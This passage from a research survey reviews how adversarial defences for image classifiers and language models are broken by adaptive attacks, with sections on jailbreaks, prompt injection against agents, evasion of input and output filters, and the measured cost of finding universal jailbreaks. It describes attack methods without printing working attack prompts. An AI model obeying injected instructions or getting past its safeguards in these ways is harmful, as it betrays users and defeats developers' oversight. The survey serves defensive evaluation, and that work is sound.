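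Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. "Nearly all" seems generous, since they found no explicit adaptive analysis in three of the thirteen papers they examined. Researchers also often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was partly because papers like theirs usually describe only the final, successful attack, so they included their first guesses and failed attempts as well.

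Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques, such as BPDA, for their 2018 study. Every successful attack by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 used tools that researchers already knew, so the weakness was in how the defences' developers had used those tools in their own tests. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve groups confirmed the results, and one did not reply.

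The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy left | What the new attack did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | skipped final steps that made the gradients unstable |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | took longer and more steps, then added a different attack |
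| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | averaged the gradient at every step |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | averaged over 40 random choices at every step |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | the same |
| Max-Mahalanobis training | 24% | under 0.5% | used the distances by which the network picks a class |
| One detector per class, plus a classifier | 30% | 11% | aimed at one wrong class at a time |
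| One detector per class, without a classifier | 55% | 37% | the same |

Some of these defences stayed fairly accurate under attack, but not always because of what they added. Mixup inference blends each picture with others before classifying it. The underlying network already had 42.5% robust accuracy without the blending, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net drops random pixels and rebuilds the picture. Combined with adversarial training, it had 32% robust accuracy, while adversarial training alone had over 40% on the same type of network. The attack used in training had been too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

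### What the successful attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping attacks simple. They started with ordinary gradient descent and a suitable loss, and added components only when that failed. Each extra component can introduce errors, and when a simple attack fails, the cause is easier to find.

An attack should also cover the whole defence where possible. One defence compressed MNIST pictures before classifying them, and its claimed accuracy was over 75% against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. But the adversarial examples used to test it were built without taking the compression into account. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression so that the attack could compute gradients through it. The median attack then needed to change 14.8 pixels, about as many as on an undefended network. The original claim was already implausible, because other researchers had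 found that changing 25 pixels was enough to make people see a different digit.

A complicated defence may depend on only one of its parts. One classifier combined three networks, four scores per class, random sampling and a detector. Only one of the four scores varied much between classes, and an attack on that score alone cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST version's randomness also made it mislabel an unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time.

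Finally, the loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always brings the attacker closer to success. The loss used to test the defence with one detector per class looked reasonable but broke this rule. In that defence, the classifier labels a picture, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. The defence paper's adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes.

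Suppose the classifier now labels a cat picture "dog". The dog detector gives the picture a score of 1, the ship detector gives it 2, and a detector needs 3 to accept. The loss counts only the ship detector's score, because it is higher. The search can raise that score to 10 while the dog detector still rejects the picture, so even a search that finds the best value of this loss could fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class, made the classifier give that label, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for each wrong class. They had at first expected this defence to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

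### k-Winners-Take-All

K-winners-take-all hides gradients on purpose, unlike most defences that hide them. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, each layer keeps only the largest tenth of its values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer computes 3.00, 2.99, 1 and 0.5 and keeps only the largest. The next layer receives 3, 0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the second value to 3.01, the next layer receives 0, 3.01, 0 and 0, and the logits change abruptly.

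The designers claimed 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network with this change, and 50.0% for one that also used adversarial training. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. They did not try attacks that query the model for scores or labels. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

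Projected gradient descent with 400 steps found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance. The true class's lead stayed almost constant over a very short distance, jumped, and then stayed constant again, so a gradient described only the flat stretch where the attacker measured it.

Measuring over a larger distance shows the overall trend. Suppose a score falls by 0.1 each time a pixel's value rises by 0.01, and is flat in between. The slope measured over a distance of 0.0001 will nearly always be zero. Over 0.03, about the size of the whole budget, the score falls by 0.3, giving a slope of −10.

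The final attack therefore averaged over 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 at every step. The paper describes this as a black-box estimate from differences in the loss, although its printed formula averages gradients. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training, so k-winners-take-all had removed almost all the benefit of that training. The attack evaluated the model two million times per picture, which would have cost about $4,800 at Clarifai's 2018 price, but someone testing their own model pays only for computing time.

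### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a detector based on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. For the predicted class $y$ and every other class $i$, the detector computes

$$\left(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\right],$$

which is the predicted class's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. The detector rejects the picture if this difference is too large for any class.

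Some invented numbers illustrate why standard attacks fail. Noise might reduce an ordinary picture's lead from 5 to 4.5, a difference of 0.5. Projected gradient descent makes the wrong class's lead as large as it can. If noise reduces that lead from 20 to 12, the difference is 8. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise often restores the correct label. If noise reduces the wrong class's lead from 0.1 to −3, the difference is 3.1. A threshold of 2 would catch both attacks.

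The designers had also tried an adaptive attack that combined projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over the noise made the wrong label more stable, but the network was still unusually confident in it. The designers claimed the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

An adversarial example has to be about as stable and as confident as an ordinary picture to pass. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture $x_t$ of another class and searched for a small change to the original that gave nearly the same logits, by minimising

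$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

An attack with a new loss always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise, and needed more computation, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the new loss over the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), detection fell to 0%, lower than the false-alarm rate on ordinary images. The detector's designers had also used EOT in their own attack, but with a loss that did not match the attacker's goal.

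Matching logits in this way is hard on an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail if the detector were combined with such a network, and they left that case open.

### A search that uses only yes-or-no answers

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) added a second check to a similar noise test. The detector runs a gradient attack on each picture and counts the steps needed to change the label. If there are too many, it rejects the picture as suspiciously far from the decision boundary. This check catches highly confident adversarial examples, which withstand noise.

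The designers' adaptive attack summed four losses, two of which had no usable gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could reduce all four at once. They also found it odd that, at one budget, attacks with the usual training loss succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks with the logit difference more than 32%, since the two normally differ by a few percentage points at most. The designers' own version of projected gradient descent used the gradient itself instead of its sign. When a network is confident, the gradient of the training loss can be 0.00001 or smaller, so each step hardly changed the image. The designers replied that they had left out the sign on purpose.

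Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss and used a binary search instead:

1. Use projected gradient descent to make a highly confident adversarial example.
2. Take a point on the straight line between this example and the original picture, and run both of the detector's checks on it.
3. If the point withstands noise but is too far from the decision boundary, move towards the original. If it is close enough to the boundary but noise changes the answer too much, move back.
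4. Stop when the point passes both checks. If it fails both, start again with a new adversarial example.

They had first tried 1,000 evenly spaced points on the line. This took several minutes per picture, because checking each point meant running an attack. It also sometimes missed the right point, because that point was less than a ten-thousandth of the way along the line from the original. Repeatedly halving the line reaches that precision in fourteen steps.

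The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. The attack used gradients only to find a starting point. The search that got past the detector used only pass-or-fail results, much as a label-only attack uses labels to find the decision boundary.

Gradient-based attacks sometimes work better than gradient-free ones. ME-Net's designers tested it against one score-based and one label-only attack, and it withstood both because randomness interferes with such attacks. An attack that averaged gradients over the defence's random choices worked much better.

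### One line of code

IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre in 2024, although the Sabre paper reported impossible results. It claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than the 10% expected from guessing. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) also pointed out a result in which accuracy rose from 83% without an attack to 94% under attack. The Sabre team replied that the defence removes noise from its inputs and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones the team used.

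The code used to test the Sabre defence contained a bug. It used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to approximate the gradient of a transformation, although the real gradient worked better. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting the single faulty line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

The Sabre team said that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new one with a rounding step that the paper had not described. They said they had left out such details because space was short and they were not fundamental. Carlini objected that the paper should have included the step if the defence needed it to be secure. The new code had the opposite bug, because it did not use BPDA for the rounding, where the attack needed it. Changing one line broke the defence again.

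The authors then said that the defence needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks, asked the conference chairs for help, and published the account on 6 May. The third version arrived at the end of May with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

Carlini also blames the reviewers, who could have rejected the paper based on its own figures. A year earlier, the same conference had accepted a paper claiming that attacks on its defence succeeded only about 30% of the time, even when each pixel could change by 2.5, more than its full range of 0 to 1.

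### Image defences broken in 2025 and 2026

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, looked more convincing. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and has several layers of the network each predict the class. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions and takes, for each class, the third-highest score among the layers. When an attacker altered a blank image until the model classified it as a cat, the result had cat-like features, as it does with models that really are robust.

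Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found signs of gradient masking. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues requires an attack to find 95% of planted adversarial examples, and the original attack found only 60%. Zhang and colleagues then built adversarial examples on a copy of the model that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, and tried them on the real model. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

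| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further tuning and the logit-difference loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 test pictures and vary by 2 to 4 percentage points between runs, but the overall fall is far larger.

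The first version of this study, from November 2024, wrongly reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160/255. Tramèr, the study's senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected version credits Fort with finding it. The corrected attack saves its pictures to disk, and a separate program tests them on the original defence.

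Fort also measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model, a preliminary result that is still less than half of the 48% first claimed. Fort argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they also change what people see. In a lecture, the audience agreed with the model that an altered picture of a house showed a road and an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain, but they saw only these two pictures and had to choose from a short list of labels.

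Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients used to attack defences that clean images with diffusion models. They also designed an attack that makes broad, low-frequency changes, which are hard for these models to remove. In tests reported by *TARO*, this attack reduced two standard versions of the defence to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack does not keep its changes within a fixed L∞ or L2 limit, so it does not refute claims of robustness within such limits. *TARO* proposes a new version that kept substantially more accuracy, but so far only the paper's own tests support this.

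In the case of a defence broken in March 2026, as with several of the thirteen, the attack's loss did not match its goal. The defence gives each class a dummy partner and trains the network to put adversarial cats in the "dummy cat" class, which the service then reports as "cat". A standard attack tries to raise any class above "cat", and the dummy is the easiest one to raise. If the logits are 2 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 1 for dog, the attack has succeeded according to its loss, but the service still reports "cat".

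*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lowered the scores of the true class and its dummy together. A leading dummy-class defence had 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 29.52% under DAWA. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had kept 47% at the same budget without dummy classes. The networks differ, but the dummies may have made the training less effective.

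### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack's results supported their view, because it only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors. But their argument only rules out automation with a fixed set of attacks, not a program that studies each defence and designs an attack for it.

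*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent break image defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. But people still have to choose the loss and find the component that misleads the search.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated some of these choices. Their tool first tries removing each layer of the defended network or replacing its gradient with an approximation. It then searches through combinations of attacks, settings and losses, testing many candidates on a few images and retesting the best quarter on more. After finding a good attack, it looks for another that works on the images the first one failed on. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly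 better. The tool can only combine parts that people have given it, and Yao and colleagues thought that fully automatic methods could not yet invent truly new attacks.

AI agents can also read a defence's paper and write code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), an agent must produce adversarial examples given a defence's paper and code. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 suitable defences with public code, and got 46 to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

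In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. By July, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents combined broke 37% of them, or about 19 of the 51, and 87% of the course exercises. The best single model they named, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke nearly as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. Messy research code was therefore a large part of the difficulty, and results on tidy exercises did not reliably predict results on real defences.

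Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. But in the March tests, giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. The benchmark also contains simplified versions of some defences, so breaking one of these does not always mean that the original defence is broken. The July 2025 scores probably understate what newer models can do. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), agents produced attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents made these attacks mostly by recombining parts of those methods.

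Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed set of attacks can test every defence. Their broader claim, that people must design each adaptive attack by hand, no longer holds for a substantial minority of real defences.

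## Do defences for language models follow the same pattern?

Defences for language models have mostly followed the same pattern as image defences. Many stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. Designs that limit what a model can do, whatever text it reads, have held up better, though they often make the system less useful.

### What the defences protect

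Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Prompt injection is a different threat that matters most for agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser on a user's behalf. Here the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Companies often add an input filter, which checks requests or retrieved documents before the model reads them, and an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it. Other monitors read the model's written reasoning or internal activity. A filter is itself a classifier, so the attacker needs a text that the filter labels harmless but that still works on the model, much like fooling an image classifier and its detector together.

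### Twelve defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences of four kinds:

- Three changed the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks.
- Four added a filter.
- Two relied on a secret, such as a hidden test task that injected instructions would disrupt.

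The researchers used four general kinds of search, none of them new: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and manual search by human testers. They chose the kinds they thought most likely to work against each defence.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against one defence that trained the model, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Training an image classifier on weak, single-step attacks had failed in a similar way. One of the secret-based defences let through 76% of attacks when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did.

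The table shows results for eight setups on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The search could make up to 800 attempts per case, and a case counts as a success if any attempt worked.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
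| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

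GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack even without a defence, so any defence added to it would have seemed perfect. PIGuard gave Gemini some real protection but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 attempts, far fewer than most label-only attacks on images. However, each attempt provided more information, because the search had access to the agent's output and, for the filters, a confidence score.

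People did better than the search, the reverse of the pattern with images. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

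A defence can still slow attackers down. In the contest, MELON reduced the share of successful attempts on one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. But these rates also depend on who took part, and for several models a larger share of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard than without it.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences for web-browsing agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but most of the defences had barely reduced the success of the fixed attack either. The effect of adaptation is clearer for SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. When it protected agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links, the fixed attack succeeded 15.9% of the time and the adaptive attack 80.6%. Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their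 attack pages. It blocked all of the fixed attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to between 39% and 77%, depending on the type of agent. They do not report testing the retrained detector against a new adaptive attack.

### Filters in commercial use

The strongest commercial filters have withstood thousands of hours of expert testing, which few published defences have faced. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports an automated attack that evaded such filters while learning only whether they flagged each query.

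*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse Anthropic's models perform under 28 jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 33.1%, but reduced the performance of the more capable Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. The attack from the ICML paper caused almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on such losses when they argue that a model is safe.

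The ICML paper suggests that a more promising response is for companies to look for patterns across many queries, as stateful defences for image services do, as well as judging each conversation separately. This could work because the paper's attack triggered many flags during development.

Prompt injection is harder to catch by monitoring the target's queries, because an attacker can prepare a web page without querying the target. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them on two others protected by the same defences. On average, 84% to 95% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the agent.

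### Why language-model defences are harder to test

A threat model for images can say that no colour value may change by more than 8/255, but text has no agreed equivalent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker send a language model any input. Without a common limit, defences are hard to compare, and testers cannot check an attack by plotting its success against the size of the change. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. For example, getting a model to repeat a harmful text supplied in the prompt reveals no new weakness.

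Success is also harder to measure. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave that decision to another language model. Rando and colleagues note that some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, and that attackers can fool them. A defence that used the same judge to filter its outputs would automatically get a perfect score.

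*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared its automatic judges with people on 600 answers. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent sent the attacker's email. But in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that one benchmark counted any use of the attacker's tool as a success, even when the tool did nothing harmful. They also had a language model remove suspicious content from everything the tools returned. This simple filter reduced the success of AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-4o from 58% to zero. They concluded that the field needed harder benchmarks with strong adaptive attacks.

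Many leading models are also closed, and companies update them without saying so. Other researchers may not be able to repeat a test, or even tell which version it covered.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the more optimistic view that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A language model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas an image classifier must label every picture correctly. The language model can refuse in uncertain cases, though refusing too often makes it useless.

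### Limiting what an agent can do

Some defences limit what malicious text can do rather than trying to recognise it. They restrict the agent's actions to what the user's request requires, or track where information came from so that text on a web page cannot decide, for example, who receives a payment. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data. Attacks on these designs were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks, because the injected text could not change the plan. According to the paper, they suit only some tasks.

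*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four defences of this general type with six filters and prompt-based defences. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve the attack. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. It rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions and is unrelated to the image defence of the same name mentioned earlier. DRIFT also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and Ma and colleagues found that defences with a learned part like this were generally easier to attack.

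The difference was largest when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do whatever is on an online to-do list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on these open-ended requests, compared with 17.3% on fully specified ones, such as a request to change an address that includes the new address. DRIFT and two similar defences, Progent and ROPE, let through at most 11% of attacks for any type of request. On many open-ended requests, however, DRIFT and Progent allowed the agent only to read information, which blocks the attacker but presumably also blocks some of what the user wanted.

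CaMeL, which tracks the flow of information, was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite published results in which no attack on CaMeL succeeded but the agent completed only 53.6% of ordinary tasks. In their own tests, an undefended agent completed 83.0%. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points in the *AutoDojo* tests.

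These results are encouraging but need further testing. Six rounds is a small number compared with 800 attempts, and the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one against some weak defences. Several of ROPE's designers also worked on *AutoDojo*.

### Measuring safeguards by the cost of breaking them

If a determined attacker can eventually break most safeguards, it may be more useful to measure how much breaking them costs. FAR.AI proposed a way to do this in July 2026. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert, and tried them on requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm. They then estimated the cost of randomly finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

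| Model | Estimated cost | Random attacks that were universal | Expert-chosen attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 | none | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 | none | none |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, credits the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, combining several filters did not stop adaptive attacks. The two findings are compatible, because FAR.AI tested only attacks that do not adapt to the model's answers. A model that resists these may still fall to an adaptive attack, so some attackers might spend less than the $14,000. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more reliable for ranking models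 than as actual prices.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how many computing operations it takes to break a model, following the older security idea of a "work factor", the effort needed to break a system. If one model breaks on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts rates them as equally weak, although the second took more effort to break.

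Their results also show why the attack that needs the least computing matters most. A gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. With ready-made templates, the larger model took only 2.8 times as much as the smaller one, so an attacker would use the templates. Even the gradient attack took only about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics card.

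*The Attacker Moves Second* takes the stricter view that a defence is not secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards. That is a sensible standard for whether a defence works in principle, but a company choosing between imperfect safeguards still needs to know which would deter more attackers. The cost of an attack is a better guide to that than its success rate alone. However, a universal jailbreak can be reused, so even one that is expensive to find may cost little per use.

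The effort needed to jailbreak a model also changes over time, falling as attacks improve and rising as developers repair defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

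## Which defences have held up, and how much protection do they give?

Two kinds of defence for image classifiers have held up: adversarial training, and methods with a mathematical proof, such as randomised smoothing. Both give only partial protection. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 models still get about a quarter of the test pictures wrong. The proofs mostly cover smaller changes.

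### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right],$$

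where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. With the settings of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a random change within 8/255 to each.
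2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures with their correct labels, and change the weights to lower it.

Each training step changes the weights, so the next step needs a new attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step with an attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

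In the earlier two-pixel picture, an attack with a budget of 0.15 changed the pixels from 0.5 each to 0.65 and 0.35, and the cat's lead over the dog fell from 1 to −0.05. Suppose a two-class model with weights of −3 and 4 and a constant of 0.5 produces that lead. One gradient step on the attacked picture, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights to −2.97 and 4.02 and the constant to 0.55. The lead on the attacked picture rises to 0.03, so the model labels it correctly again.

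Adversarial training survived the 2018 study of conference defences because it doesn't depend on hiding gradients. It adds no rounding, randomness or long loop to the classifier, and it trains the network against a strong attack. In that study, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives RobustBench's later figure for the defence as 44%, so years of stronger attacks had lowered it by only about three percentage points.

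### The best scores

Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the leaderboard's best ImageNet model had 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024, and several published results are higher.

| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million generated, plus real ones |
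| The same with MeanSparse (top of leaderboard) | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.28% | no more |
| ViT-L/2 | CIFAR-10 | 95.76% | 74.97% | generated and real |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse (top of leaderboard) | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% | 1.3 million real |
| ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% | 1.3 billion from the web, plus ImageNet |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the first model, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Both top models on the leaderboard add a step from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values around their averages. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy by 1.57 percentage points. Suppressing small variations resembles rounding, which can hide gradients, so this gain is less certain than the 73.71% robust accuracy the network had without the added step.

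Generated pictures account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 real training pictures. The ViT-L/2 model in the table comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues. In the paper's test of a smaller model, robust accuracy was 56.85% with real pictures alone and 73.77% when a diffusion model had generated 90% of the training pictures. Both figures come from a 40-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

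Some of the improvement may be specific to the test set. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test pictures that benefited most were the ones most like the generated training pictures. Training on as little as 1% of the generated pictures, chosen for their similarity to the test set, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. A service whose customers send other kinds of pictures may therefore get less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

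On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ViT-g/14, a model with a billion weights. To save computing, they first trained it on pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, using a weak two-step attack, and then briefly on larger pictures, using a three-step attack. This still took about 15 times as much computing as the previous best model. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54%.

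### How far more computing can take it

Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limit by training hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data. For perfectly realistic generated pictures, their formula for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

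where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, nearly a billion times as many as the 73.71% model needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics cards of 2024.

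People also misclassify some attacked pictures. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best model. The researchers judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed their original class, because they were ambiguous or looked like a different animal or vehicle. If people labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

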